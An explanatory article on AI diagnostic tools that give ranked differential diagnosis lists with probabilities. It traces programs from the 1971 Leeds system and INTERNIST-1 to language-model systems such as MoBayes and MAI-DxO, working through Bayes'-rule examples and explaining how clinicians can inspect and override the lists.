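# AI differential diagnosis lists with probabilities, and whether clinicians can follow and override them

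## What a ranked diagnosis list with probabilities is

A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually with the most probable first. Clinicians make these lists in their heads or in the notes. A diagnostic decision support system is software that suggests diagnoses to a clinician. Some of these systems show a differential diagnosis with a probability beside each condition, and update the probabilities whenever someone enters a new symptom, examination finding or test result. Hospitals have tried such programs since the early 1970s. Many recent ones use language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, like those behind chatbots. The argument for showing the whole list instead of only the top answer is that clinicians can oversee the system better when they see which conditions it is considering and which finding changed the probabilities,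 because they can then disagree with a specific part of its assessment.

For a 19-year-old man with a day of abdominal pain, an AI tool in the emergency department might list appendicitis at 60%, non-specific abdominal pain (pain that settles without anyone finding a cause) at 30%, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) at 6%, and everything else at 4%. The man either has appendicitis or does not, so the 60% means that among many patients with the same recorded findings, about 60 in 100 should turn out to have it. Anyone with enough follow-up records can check this. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the diagnoses turn out to be correct.

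Then the blood test comes back with a raised white cell count. Suppose 80% of patients with appendicitis have a raised count, 30% of those with non-specific pain, 80% of those with cholecystitis and 50% of the rest. Each of these percentages is called a likelihood, the probability of a finding in patients who have a given disease. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives a probability of about 75% for appendicitis and about 14% for non-specific pain. The probability of appendicitis before the test, 60%, is called the prior probability, and the probability after it, 75%, is called the posterior probability.

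A clinician overrides the system when she rejects or changes its conclusion or the information it based that conclusion on. She may find the belly soft, doubt the 75% probability of appendicitis, and write down a different diagnosis. Or she may notice that the blood result belongs to the patient in the next bed and delete it, which returns the probability of appendicitis to 60%. She can delete the result only if the software shows which findings it used and lets her edit them.

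### Lists, rankings, scores and probabilities

Many diagnostic programs give less than a ranked list with probabilities. An unordered list, such as a textbook's causes of jaundice, helps clinicians avoid overlooking a diagnosis. A ranking adds order but does not show how much more likely one diagnosis is than another. Miller (2010), who co-developed the 1980s program Quick Medical Reference (QMR), describes an example in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. Given a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell measure, QMR produced 135 ranked possibilities, headed by subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. A reader cannot tell from the order alone whether endocarditis was nearly certain or barely more likely than the leukaemia further down.

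Other programs attach a number to each diagnosis to show the system's confidence, which may or may not be a true probability. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital introduced in 1986, ranks its diagnoses with an algorithm that *Data Processing and Text Mining Technologies on Electronic Medical Records*, a 2018 review, calls a "pseudoprobability" algorithm. Such scores are fine for ranking, but a clinician who reads them as percentages may misjudge how likely each diagnosis is, because a diagnosis that scores 80 is not necessarily twice as probable as one that scores 40.

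Probabilities that sum to one are the strongest kind of claim. If the probability of appendicitis rises, the probability of something else must fall, and each figure can be checked against outcomes. But dividing any set of positive scores by their total makes them sum to one, whether or not they are calibrated. The sum also covers only the conditions that the designers put on the list, and it assumes that the patient has exactly one of them. Jones and Jones (2022), in *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy*, give the example of a clot in a leg vein that travels to the lung. The patient has both conditions, each explains some of the findings, and a program that allows only one explanation can underrate the right answer.

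### Readable, inspectable, correct

Three properties of a diagnosis list are easy to confuse: whether the clinician can read it, whether the clinician can check the reasoning behind it, and whether it is right. A system can have one without the others.

A chatbot can print a readable table of diagnoses and percentages. But according to *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026), the language model behind it keeps no explicit probability for each disease that anyone could inspect, and it produces the percentages by predicting text, as it does the rest of its answer. In the paper's system, MoBayes, a language model turns the patient's words into coded findings, and a separate module applies Bayes' rule to a table of priors and likelihoods. An auditor can open the table and redo the calculation.

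A program can show every step of its arithmetic and still give a probability that is too high. Jones and Jones describe a chest X-ray that shows an enlarged left atrium, one of the heart's chambers, followed by an ultrasound scan that shows the same thing. The scan adds a little information because it is the more specific test, but the two results are largely the same evidence. A program that treats them as independent counts that evidence twice and becomes overconfident. MoBayes, as Kesmen and colleagues set it up, assumes that findings are independent once the disease is known, which is the assumption Jones and Jones warn about. Making the computation inspectable doesn't prevent this mistake, but it lets a clinician who knows to look for it find it.

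### Diagnostic programs before language models

The idea predates the hardware that could run it. In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) proposed using symbolic logic, probability and value theory (weighing good and bad outcomes) to help understand how physicians reason.

In Leeds, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues built a working program to diagnose the cause of a single complaint, acute abdominal pain. The doctor filled in a form, and the program used Bayes' rule to calculate and print a probability for each of seven conditions. For eleven months of 1971, the team ran it alongside the surgical staff, who did not see its output. Its top diagnosis matched the final one in 279 of 304 patients, or 91.8%, while the most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%. Eight of the program's 25 failures were patients with conditions outside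 the seven, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, which the program could not have listed whatever the evidence.

The program was less accurate when it was used more widely than in the original Leeds study. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested it in eight British hospitals, where its most probable diagnosis was correct in 68.2% of 5,739 cases. This slightly understates its accuracy, because doctors skipped the program when they thought the diagnosis obvious, and including those cases raises the figure to just over 70%. Adams and colleagues attributed the gap to the examining doctors, who were more junior than the registrars (fairly senior trainees) in the original study. If so, accuracy fell because the findings entered into the program were poorer, not because its calculations had got worse.

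Elsewhere the field was moving away from probability. Szolovits and Pauker's *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* dates this shift to the early 1970s, when the researcher Anthony Gorry rejected the older flowchart and probabilistic methods and the first expert systems matched human specialists on narrow tasks. The most ambitious of the new programs was INTERNIST-1, which aimed to cover all of internal medicine. The physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople began it at the University of Pittsburgh, and Miller joined them as a medical student.

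INTERNIST-1 stored a profile for each disease, with 85 findings on average, and gave each finding two numbers. "Evoking strength", from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding pointed to the disease, and "frequency", from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease had the finding. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice has an evoking strength of 1 because the disease is an unusual cause of jaundice, and a frequency of 3 because about half of patients with the disease are jaundiced. The frequencies are coarse likelihoods taken from the published literature, while the evoking strengths came mainly from the judgement of Myers and other senior clinicians. Anyone could inspect these numbers, but a total built from them is a score, not a probability.

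In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on difficult published cases. It did well enough to become famous, but the test also showed that it could not represent how an illness develops over time. Appendicitis typically starts as pain around the navel, which moves to the lower right within hours and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel inflammation, might have the same pains and fever over a long period and in a different order. INTERNIST-1 could distinguish the two only by a single entry, "acute" or "chronic" pain. Pople designed a successor that could handle time, anatomy and severity, but it needed new disease profiles. Myers, who had already spent ten years on the existing ones, said he did not have another hundred years to spend on the new ones.

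By the early 1990s several general programs were on sale. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared DXplain, QMR, Iliad (another program for internal medicine) and Meditel on 105 hard cases that ten expert clinicians had written up from real patients. Each program returned a ranked list, and none beat the others on every measure. Results also depended on the task and the user. Two physicians who knew QMR but were not experts in it entered the charts of 154 patients referred with an undiagnosed illness. One reached the correct diagnosis in 40% of cases and the other in 36%. The usual description of these programs as accurate but ignored fits the one used at Leeds in 1971 much better than it fits the general programs.

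### Why doctors made little use of them

None of these systems became a routine part of diagnosis the way laboratory tests are, but they were not entirely ignored. Miller (1994), in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, agreed that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use but thought the remark gave a misleading picture of the state of the art. The 2018 review describes DXplain as still widely used in American hospitals.

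Typing was a large part of the trouble. Miller recalls that an INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes because the clinician had to translate the case into a vocabulary that grew to 5,000 findings, enter the findings, and wait while the program worked. The Leeds program needed much less input. In the eight hospitals, doctors ran the computer themselves in 44.5% of possible cases, and research assistants ran it in another 29.6%. Time was still the main complaint, and 30.3% of the 76 users who answered a survey afterwards called the program time-consuming when they were busy.

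Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, made a different criticism, aimed at their own earlier work. They blamed the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs partly on the early developers' ambitious model of consultation. Shortliffe (1991), in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, gives the clearest account of what they meant. The physician went to the program for advice, answered its questions, and otherwise let it run the conversation and deferred to its recommendations. This model wasted the physician's skill as an observer and gave the physician too little say in how the program's knowledge applied to the case.

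QMR was designed to do better. Besides producing ranked lists, it let the clinician propose a diagnosis and then listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and the findings worth checking next. This is close to what a clinician needs to challenge a ranked list. The product still failed. Miller guesses that sales faltered because of training, since able clinicians could not use QMR productively after an hour's lecture and needed to work through their own problems beside an experienced user.

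Language models have removed the typing obstacle. A clinician can paste in the notes, or a patient can write "I think I had a fever", and the model does the coding. Kesmen and colleagues conclude that the old systems were limited by their interface, not their reasoning. That seems to understate the problems with the reasoning, given how INTERNIST-1 handled appendicitis, and it addresses only half of the Greek Oracle complaint. A chatbot that takes in a whole case and returns an answer is quick to consult, but it is still an oracle in Miller and Masarie's sense if the clinician cannot inspect the findings and weights behind the answer.

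One question about any modern list is whether a clinician can follow and overrule both the findings it uses and its conclusion. Much of the answer can be found by examining the software. The other question is whether clinicians judge better with the list than without it, which requires studying the clinicians. In the eight-hospital study, the first doctor's diagnosis was right 45.7% of the time before the project began and 64.8% of the time with the computer and its structured forms. Doctors who had only the paper form, and never saw a probability, were right 56.7% of the time. More than half of the gain therefore came from asking doctors to examine the patient systematically and write down what they found.

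## How Bayes' rule updates the list

A clinician who wants to challenge a probability needs to know what went into it. Programs that calculate their probabilities explicitly store two kinds of number: a prior for each diagnosis, and a likelihood for each pairing of a diagnosis with a finding. When a finding arrives, the program multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one:

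posterior of a diagnosis = (its prior × its likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over every diagnosis on the list)

The posteriors become the priors for the next finding. Since each finding only multiplies the probabilities by its likelihoods, the order of entry doesn't matter, and the program can remove a finding by dividing by those likelihoods.

### A worked patient

An invented patient, a 58-year-old woman, comes to the emergency department with chest pain and breathlessness. The figures are illustrative, not clinical estimates. Her list has four entries: pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung arteries), pneumonia, acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one) and "other". The doctor notices that one of her legs is swollen. Later the laboratory reports a negative D-dimer, a blood test for the fragments that clots release as they break down.

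| Diagnosis | Prior | Likelihood of one-sided leg swelling | After the swelling | Likelihood of a negative D-dimer | After the D-dimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Other | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

For embolism, the first product is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040. The other three products are 0.015, 0.010 and 0.020, so the total is 0.085. Dividing 0.040 by 0.085 gives embolism a probability of 0.47. (The rounded figures in that column add up to 1.01.) Pneumonia drops from 0.30 to 0.18, even with no new information about her lungs, because embolism accounts for the swelling much better. A negative D-dimer is rare in embolism, so it lowers the probability of embolism to 0.07, below its starting value of 0.10.

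The same calculation is easier to do by hand with odds. The odds of embolism to pneumonia start at 1 to 3. Swelling is eight times as common in embolism as in pneumonia (0.40 against 0.05), so its likelihood ratio is 8 and the odds become 8 to 3. The negative D-dimer has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which leaves odds of 0.8 to 3, about the same ratio as 0.07 to 0.27.

Comparing embolism with everything else on the list is less simple, because the likelihood of a negative D-dimer without embolism is an average over the other three diagnoses, weighted by their current probabilities. Here the average is about 0.57, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.09. The ratio would change for a patient with a different mix of alternatives, so a single published likelihood ratio for a test is never quite right for every patient.

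### Findings that count twice

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the findings are independent once the disease is known. Suppose the doctor also enters a tender calf, and the program stores the same likelihoods for tenderness as for swelling. It multiplies by eight a second time, and the probability of embolism rises from 0.47 to 0.88. But the swelling and tenderness probably come from the same clot, so the program is probably counting the same evidence twice. The negative D-dimer then lowers the probability only to 0.39, instead of 0.07.

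The right likelihood for the second finding is its frequency among patients who already have the first. If 90% of embolism patients with a swollen leg also have a tender calf, and 60% of patients with a swollen leg but no embolism do, the likelihood ratio for tenderness is 1.5. The probability of embolism then rises to 0.57.

*Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating even a test whose positive result means almost nothing eventually gives an accurate diagnosis, as long as the results stay independent given the disease. If a separate gold-standard test establishes who has the disease, researchers can check for this independence by comparing the repeated test's accuracy with the accuracy that the same mathematics predicts for independent results.

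Storing the correct likelihood for every combination of findings is impossible on a large scale, since twenty yes-or-no findings have more than a million combinations. Jones and Jones instead group overlapping findings under an intermediate condition. For example, their program groups knee pain, swelling and redness under joint inflammation and limits the group's total weight. The grouping has to be specific to each disease. A slipped disc in the lower back can cause knee pain without swelling or redness, so the three findings don't overlap for that diagnosis.

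### Diseases that are not on the list

A diagnosis missing from the list in effect has a prior of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. If the woman has a tear in her aorta and no row covers it, signs of the tear only shift probability among the listed diagnoses. Without the "other" row, updating on the swelling and the D-dimer would have given pneumonia a probability of 0.48, acute coronary syndrome 0.39 and embolism 0.13. Those figures add up to one and look as authoritative as those in the table.

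The obvious repair is to add an "other" category, but it needs likelihoods too. These are averages over many conditions, weighted by how probable each condition is, and the weights change as findings come in. Jones and Jones work through a similar problem with meningitis, which they take to be 82% viral and 18% bacterial. A spinal-fluid culture grows bacteria in 95% of bacterial cases and, in their allowance for noise, 2% of viral cases, so the likelihood of a positive culture for meningitis as a whole is about 0.19. After one positive culture, the probability that the meningitis is bacterial is more than 90%, and the likelihood of another finding typical of bacterial meningitis should be far higher than the original mix implies. If a program keeps the likelihoods for "other" fixed, it will raise the probability of that category too slowly when the evidence points to one rare disease within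 it.

Tests of these programs often cannot detect the problem. Chishti, Jaggi and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Differential Diagnosis*, state that they assume the list includes every possible disease and that a single disease explains the symptoms. Their model covers the 15 most common causes of fever in India. It put the right diagnosis among its first three in 85% of cases, compared with 67% for six doctors. But the specialists who wrote the 90 test cases based every one on those same 15 diseases, so the test did not show how the model handles any other disease. Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, tested the symptom checker of Babylon Health, a now-defunct British company. All 100 of their cases also came from conditions that the system modelled. The early Leeds trial did expose such failures,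 because it used real patients.

Kesmen and colleagues acknowledge that MoBayes has a closed list, and point out that it can return no answer when no diagnosis reaches a set threshold. That should help when the patient's findings fit nothing on the list, but not when the patient has an unlisted disease that closely resembles a listed one, because the listed one will then cross the threshold.

### More than one disease at once

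The woman might have both pneumonia and an embolism, but a list whose probabilities must sum to one cannot show that. To allow for it, a program has to give each disease its own probability of being present, and those probabilities can add up to more than one.

The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each disease and each finding, arrows from diseases to the findings they cause, and probabilities attached to the arrows. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (Shwe and Cooper, 2013; first presented in 1990) describes such a network, built from the INTERNIST-1 disease profiles, with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows. For one published case with three final diagnoses, the network gave paralysis of one side of the body a probability of 0.99, emboli of fatty arterial material 0.99, and an embolus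 in the brain 0.95. All three were correct, and their probabilities sum to 2.93.

A network like this needs the probability of each finding under every combination of diseases that could cause it. For a finding with ten possible causes, that is 1,024 numbers. The noisy-OR assumption reduces them to ten. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019) explains that, under this assumption, each disease that is present has an independent chance of producing the finding, and the finding appears if at least one of them produces it. If pneumonia alone causes a cough in 80% of patients and embolism alone in 30%, a patient with both has no cough only if neither disease produces one. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the chance of a cough is 86%.

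Under Shwe and Cooper's formula, a patient with none of the 534 diseases could not have a cough. Later networks add a "leak", a small probability that something outside the model produced the finding. It plays roughly the same role for findings as the "other" row does for diagnoses. Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMedTOD*, set it at 0.001 for every symptom. If a disease produces a symptom in half its patients, the symptom is then about 500 times as probable with that disease as with one that has no arrow to the symptom, so one misheard answer can nearly eliminate the right diagnosis. With a leak of 0.02, the noise figure in Jones and Jones's examples, the ratio would be about 25.

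Noisy-OR also assumes that diseases never cancel each other out. Jones and Jones mention a patient with one disease that lowers body temperature and another that raises it, whose temperature should end up in between. If two diseases cause fever by the same mechanism, having both may make fever no more likely than having the stronger one alone.

Shwe and Cooper's network also had no arrows between diseases, although one disease can cause another. In a second published case, the patient had secondary pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the lung arteries caused by another illness. The network ranked it 211th, with a probability of 0.00066, and ranked the primary form first, at 0.99. The missing arrows are a likely reason for the low ranking, since the patient also had a narrowed heart valve (listed at 0.80), which can cause the secondary form.

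Jones and Jones deal with this by grouping causally linked diseases into clusters. Suppose that, given the evidence, the probability is 0.15 for a leg clot alone, 0.10 for a lung clot alone, 0.35 for both together and 0.40 for pneumonia. The clot cluster then has a probability of 0.60 and pneumonia 0.40, which sum to 1. Listed individually, the leg clot has a probability of 0.50, the lung clot 0.45 and pneumonia 0.40, which sum to 1.35. A screen that shows only the individual diseases will appear to contain an arithmetic error unless it explains that the two clots can occur together.

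Allowing for every combination of diseases takes a great deal of computation. Shwe and Cooper calculated that a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10<sup>144</sup> years to go through all the combinations of 534 diseases. They estimated the probabilities by random sampling instead, and ran a desktop Macintosh for 64 hours on each case to get their reference answers. Saley and colleagues have far more computing power, but they want the list to update during a conversation. Their program therefore assumes that exactly one disease is present, even though their network has noisy-OR arrows and a layer of risk factors. A clinician therefore can't tell from the term "Bayesian network" whether a system can handle two diagnoses at once.

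### Findings that are uncertain

So far each finding has been definitely present or definitely absent. Patients say things like "I think I had a fever". Kesmen and colleagues treat such an answer as soft evidence, which moves the probabilities less than a definite answer would. MoBayes attaches one of five fixed weights to each answer, from 1.00 for a clear yes or no down to 0.05 for something close to meaningless. "I think so" and "maybe" get 0.50. The program then replaces the likelihood with a diluted one:

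diluted likelihood = weight × likelihood + (1 − weight)

Suppose fever has a likelihood of 0.20 in embolism, 0.80 in pneumonia, 0.10 in acute coronary syndrome and 0.20 in "other". A definite fever, entered after the D-dimer, would raise the woman's probability of pneumonia from 0.27 to 0.64. If the fever is given a weight of 0.50 instead, the likelihoods become 0.60, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.60, and the probability of pneumonia rises only to 0.37.

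In the formula, a weight of 0.80 means that 20% of patients without the finding would have given the same answer. Readers can easily mistake the weight for the chance that the finding is real, and the difference matters most for uncommon findings. If the program had recorded the woman's leg swelling with a weight of 0.80, the likelihood ratio would have fallen from 8 to about 2, and the probability of embolism would have risen to 0.19 instead of 0.47. A clinician who saw "80% confidence" beside the swelling would probably expect it to raise the probability more than that.

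The weights also don't correct answers that the software records wrongly but with high confidence. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses that MoBayes had committed to in simulated consultations, where six language models were used to interpret the answers. In 41 of them, the program had accepted at least three findings that were not in the simulated patient's profile.

### Choosing the next question

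A program that assigns explicit probabilities to diagnoses can also calculate which question is expected to reduce uncertainty most. The standard measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in entropy over the possible answers. Entropy measures uncertainty and is 0 bits when one diagnosis is certain and 2 bits when four are equally likely.

After the leg swelling is taken into account, the woman's list has an entropy of 1.81 bits. Based on the stored likelihoods, the D-dimer has a 68% chance of being positive, which would lower the entropy to 1.44 bits, and a 32% chance of being negative, which would lower it to 1.79. The weighted average is 1.55, so the expected gain from the test is about 0.25 bits. A definite answer about fever has an expected gain of 0.18 bits, so the program would choose the D-dimer.

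A doctor might reasonably ask about fever first, since the question is free and the blood test isn't. Entropy also doesn't account for how serious a disease is, so an embolism counts the same as a strained muscle. Here, a negative D-dimer hardly changes the entropy, but it lowers the probability of a potentially fatal embolism from 0.47 to 0.07, which may be what the doctor needed to know. Jones and Jones's program accounts for estimated costs when it suggests findings to check. To recommend how urgently a patient should seek care, Babylon's program combined the probability of each disease with the harm it could do. It also used both probability and severity to decide which conditions to display.

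MoBayes chooses each question by plain information gain, looking only one question ahead. Kesmen and colleagues print a consultation with a simulated patient who has chest pain from a collapsed lung. The program's third question was about the colour of a rash, and it did not ask about previous collapsed lungs until the fourteenth. It finished by giving the right diagnosis a probability of 0.999. In a separate test on 50 simulated patients, it ranked the right diagnosis first for 76% of them. Giving some extra weight to questions that separate the three leading diagnoses raised this to 88%, a difference of six patients, while a heavier weight lowered it to 72%.

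### Where the priors and likelihoods come from

Shwe and Cooper took their priors from about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. Priors from hospital inpatients are a poor guide to a family doctor's patients, and they go out of date when disease rates change. Shwe and Cooper converted INTERNIST-1's five-point frequency scale into likelihoods of 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985, using Randolph Miller's judgement of what each point meant.

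Counting cases in patient records avoids that guesswork, but Jones and Jones point out that real records leave a lot out and that clinicians write them to document care, obtain payment and limit legal risk. One version of MoBayes uses about a million synthetic records generated from an existing medical knowledge base, so counting them recovers that knowledge base's assumptions. Saley and colleagues instead had a language model supply the probabilities.

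Some systems apply Bayes' rule to numbers that don't estimate how common anything is. *MedKGI* (2025) sets each disease's prior by how similar its name is in meaning to the patient's symptoms. It then gives every symptom linked to a disease the same likelihood, one divided by the number of linked symptoms. Each symptom gets 0.02 if the disease has 50 recorded symptoms and 0.20 if it has five, so a symptom counts less towards a disease that has been documented more thoroughly. The result may still be useful for choosing which questions to ask, but there is no reason to read it as the percentage of such patients who have the disease.

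Errors in the priors matter less when there are more findings. Kesmen and colleagues compared priors based on disease frequency with equal priors for all 49 diseases. With either set, MoBayes put the right diagnosis first in 70% of 50 simulated patients. Equal priors got two more patients right among those with rare diseases and two fewer among those with moderately common ones. The program asks at least twelve questions before it settles on a diagnosis, and by then the evidence mostly outweighs the priors. The woman with the swollen leg had fewer findings, and equal priors would have made her final probability of embolism 0.19 instead of 0.07.

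Babylon's network combined several of these sources. According to Razzaki and colleagues, medical experts drew the links between risk factors, diseases and symptoms. The priors came from epidemiological data where available, and several independent experts estimated the likelihoods. Richens and colleagues later tested a network of this kind against 44 doctors on 1,671 written cases. They matched the length of the network's list to the doctor's, which averaged 2.6 diseases, and counted an answer as right if the list included the true disease. Ranking by posterior probability scored 72.5%, and the doctors 71.4%. The cases used the network's own vocabulary for symptoms where possible, which would have helped the program.

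Richens and colleagues then changed how the diseases were ranked without changing the network. They objected that the posterior measures how likely a patient is to have a disease, not how well the disease explains the symptoms. An elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue may well have emphysema, because many elderly smokers do, but angina better explains his symptoms. So they ranked diseases by how many of the patient's symptoms they would expect to disappear if that disease were cured. This raised the test score to about 77%, with the largest gains on rare diseases. The ranking is now based on an expected number of symptoms rather than a probability, so a clinician using the list would need to know that the first disease is the best explanation of the symptoms but may not be the most probable disease.

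## How language-model systems produce the probabilities

Systems built on language models get their probabilities in different ways, though the resulting lists can look identical on a screen. Some ask the model to write both the diagnoses and the percentages. Others ask it for estimates, such as how likely an answer would be under each hypothesis, and combine them with a formula. MoBayes does not use the model for any part of the calculation.

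### The model writes its own confidence

The simplest way to get a percentage from a language model is to ask for one. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulated consultations. The program runs several copies of a language model, each with its own instructions. One copy plays the patient and answers only from a written case, while another asks the doctor's questions. After each answer, a third copy reads the conversation and lists three candidate diagnoses, each with a short reason and a confidence score. The consultation ends when a diagnosis reaches 95% confidence. If none has after 20 turns, the consultation ends anyway and the program takes the diagnosis with the highest confidence on the last list.

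In the basic version, the copy of the model that writes the list works from the conversation each time, without its earlier lists. If appendicitis goes from 60% to 75% after a blood test, the program has not calculated the 75% from the 60%. The rise may be reasonable, but a clinician has no calculation to check. To find out how much the blood test mattered, she would have to delete the result from the conversation and ask the model again.

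The full system adds more copies. One summarises the conversation, and another looks for missing evidence. Ten more act as a general physician and nine specialists, and each proposes three diagnoses. The program consults a database of medical knowledge, which scores diseases by how many of the patient's symptoms they match. Selector copies then choose the final three diagnoses based on each specialist's relevance and how well the candidates fit the conversation. No formula links the specialists' scores or the symptom counts to the final confidence.

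With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, the full system was 10.3% more accurate than the basic version on a benchmark of 4,421 cases, closing 52.3% of the gap to a model given the whole case from the start. Sanghvi and colleagues also varied whether the question-writing copy first saw the current diagnoses at the second, fifth or tenth turn. Accuracy differed by 18.1% between the second and the tenth. The tenth worked best, probably because an early list is based on little evidence and steers the questions towards the diagnoses already on it.

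The 95% stopping point was chosen because it worked well on 300 separate cases. That does not mean that diagnoses with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

In Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the language model also ranks the diagnoses itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model that plays a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps the three most likely diagnoses in order of probability. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best separate them, and "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests that add little, and "Dr. Checklist" checks the test names and the consistency of the reasoning. The panel then asks questions, orders tests or, if its certainty exceeds a threshold, gives a diagnosis.

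In the role of Dr. Hypothesis, the model is supposed to update the probabilities "in a Bayesian manner" after each finding. The paper gives no priors, likelihoods or formula for this, and the program does not carry out the calculation.

One printed transcript describes a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her kidneys and large blood vessels. The panel ranks IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder) first, Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare overgrowth of one type of immune cell) second and lymphoma third. It orders a blood test for IgG4, which comes back normal. The next list has Erdheim-Chester disease first, lymphoma second and IgG4-related disease last. The reason for the change is easy to follow, but neither list has percentages, so a reader can't tell whether IgG4-related disease fell to 30% or to 3%.

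#### Accuracy and cost

Nori and colleagues tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, held the full case and revealed findings only when the panel requested them. Another model checked the final diagnosis against the published one. The researchers also estimated the cost of the visits and tests at American prices. The panel results below come from runs using OpenAI's o3 model.

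| Who diagnosed | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy advantage over the physicians comes from the underlying model, since o3 alone scored 78.6%. One panel without a budget added 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but it cut the cost by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. Nori and colleagues credit Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with making the system change course when the evidence went against it, based on reading cases where the panel and o3 alone disagreed. Rerunning the cases without Dr. Hypothesis would be a stronger test.

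The physicians' 19.9% score is hard to interpret because they worked under restrictions. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. Nori and colleagues banned these sources because the cases and their answers are online. In practice, a generalist would look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The physicians also saw only the 56 most recent cases, but this didn't disadvantage them, since MAI-DxO scored 83.9% on the same 56.

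A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, relaxed the rule. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate, compared with 22% for physicians without references and 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and the web. Access to references therefore closed roughly a quarter of the gap on these journal cases. On a second set of cases, from American emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were still generalists, working on cases that specialists or whole teams would normally handle. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), the published system still keeps three diagnoses and reorders them as evidence arrives.

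The Gatekeeper is another weak point. When the panel or a physician requests a test that the published case doesn't report, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, and it has access to the correct diagnosis. Sanghvi and colleagues argue that this kind of set-up can inflate accuracy. In Nori and colleagues' own check, physicians reviewed 508 Gatekeeper responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis. But a realistic invented result can still point towards the answer. The woman's normal IgG4 level was invented, and it did this by counting against the panel's leading diagnosis.

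### The model supplies the inputs and a formula combines them

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) also starts with diagnoses and confidence scores that a language model has written. It then adjusts the scores with a Bayesian update that accounts for the diagnoses from earlier rounds. The update is meant to keep the entropy of the list from staying the same as answers come in.

The update also uses temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that makes a set of probabilities more even or less even without changing their order. A temperature of 2, for example, takes the square root of each probability and divides it by the sum of the square roots, so 80%, 15% and 5% become 59%, 26% and 15%.

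MedClarify adds each answer to the patient's record, and the model assesses the longer record again. Combining the new scores with the old ones risks counting evidence twice, because both reflect the earlier record. Suppose the model gives appendicitis 60% and everything else 40%, then repeats those figures because the patient's next answer is uninformative. Multiplying the old figures by the new ones and rescaling to 100% would still raise appendicitis to 69%. Flattening the new figures first, with a temperature of 2, would limit the increase, leaving appendicitis at 65%. The problem disappears only if the new scores reflect the latest answer alone.

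The model drafts several questions, some to refute the leading diagnosis, some to confirm a lower-ranked one, and one to explore something else. The system then picks the question with the highest expected information gain, calculated with a modified form of entropy. It matches each diagnosis to a code in the International Classification of Diseases and treats related conditions as contributing less uncertainty. A list split between two kinds of pneumonia therefore counts as less uncertain than one split between pneumonia and a heart attack, even if the percentages are the same.

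In one printed case, a 50-year-old man had had severe lower chest pain for an hour, caused by acute pancreatitis. A version of MedClarify that asks questions without calculating their value asked ten, mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and wrongly diagnosed acute coronary syndrome. The full system asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had recently drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnosed pancreatitis.

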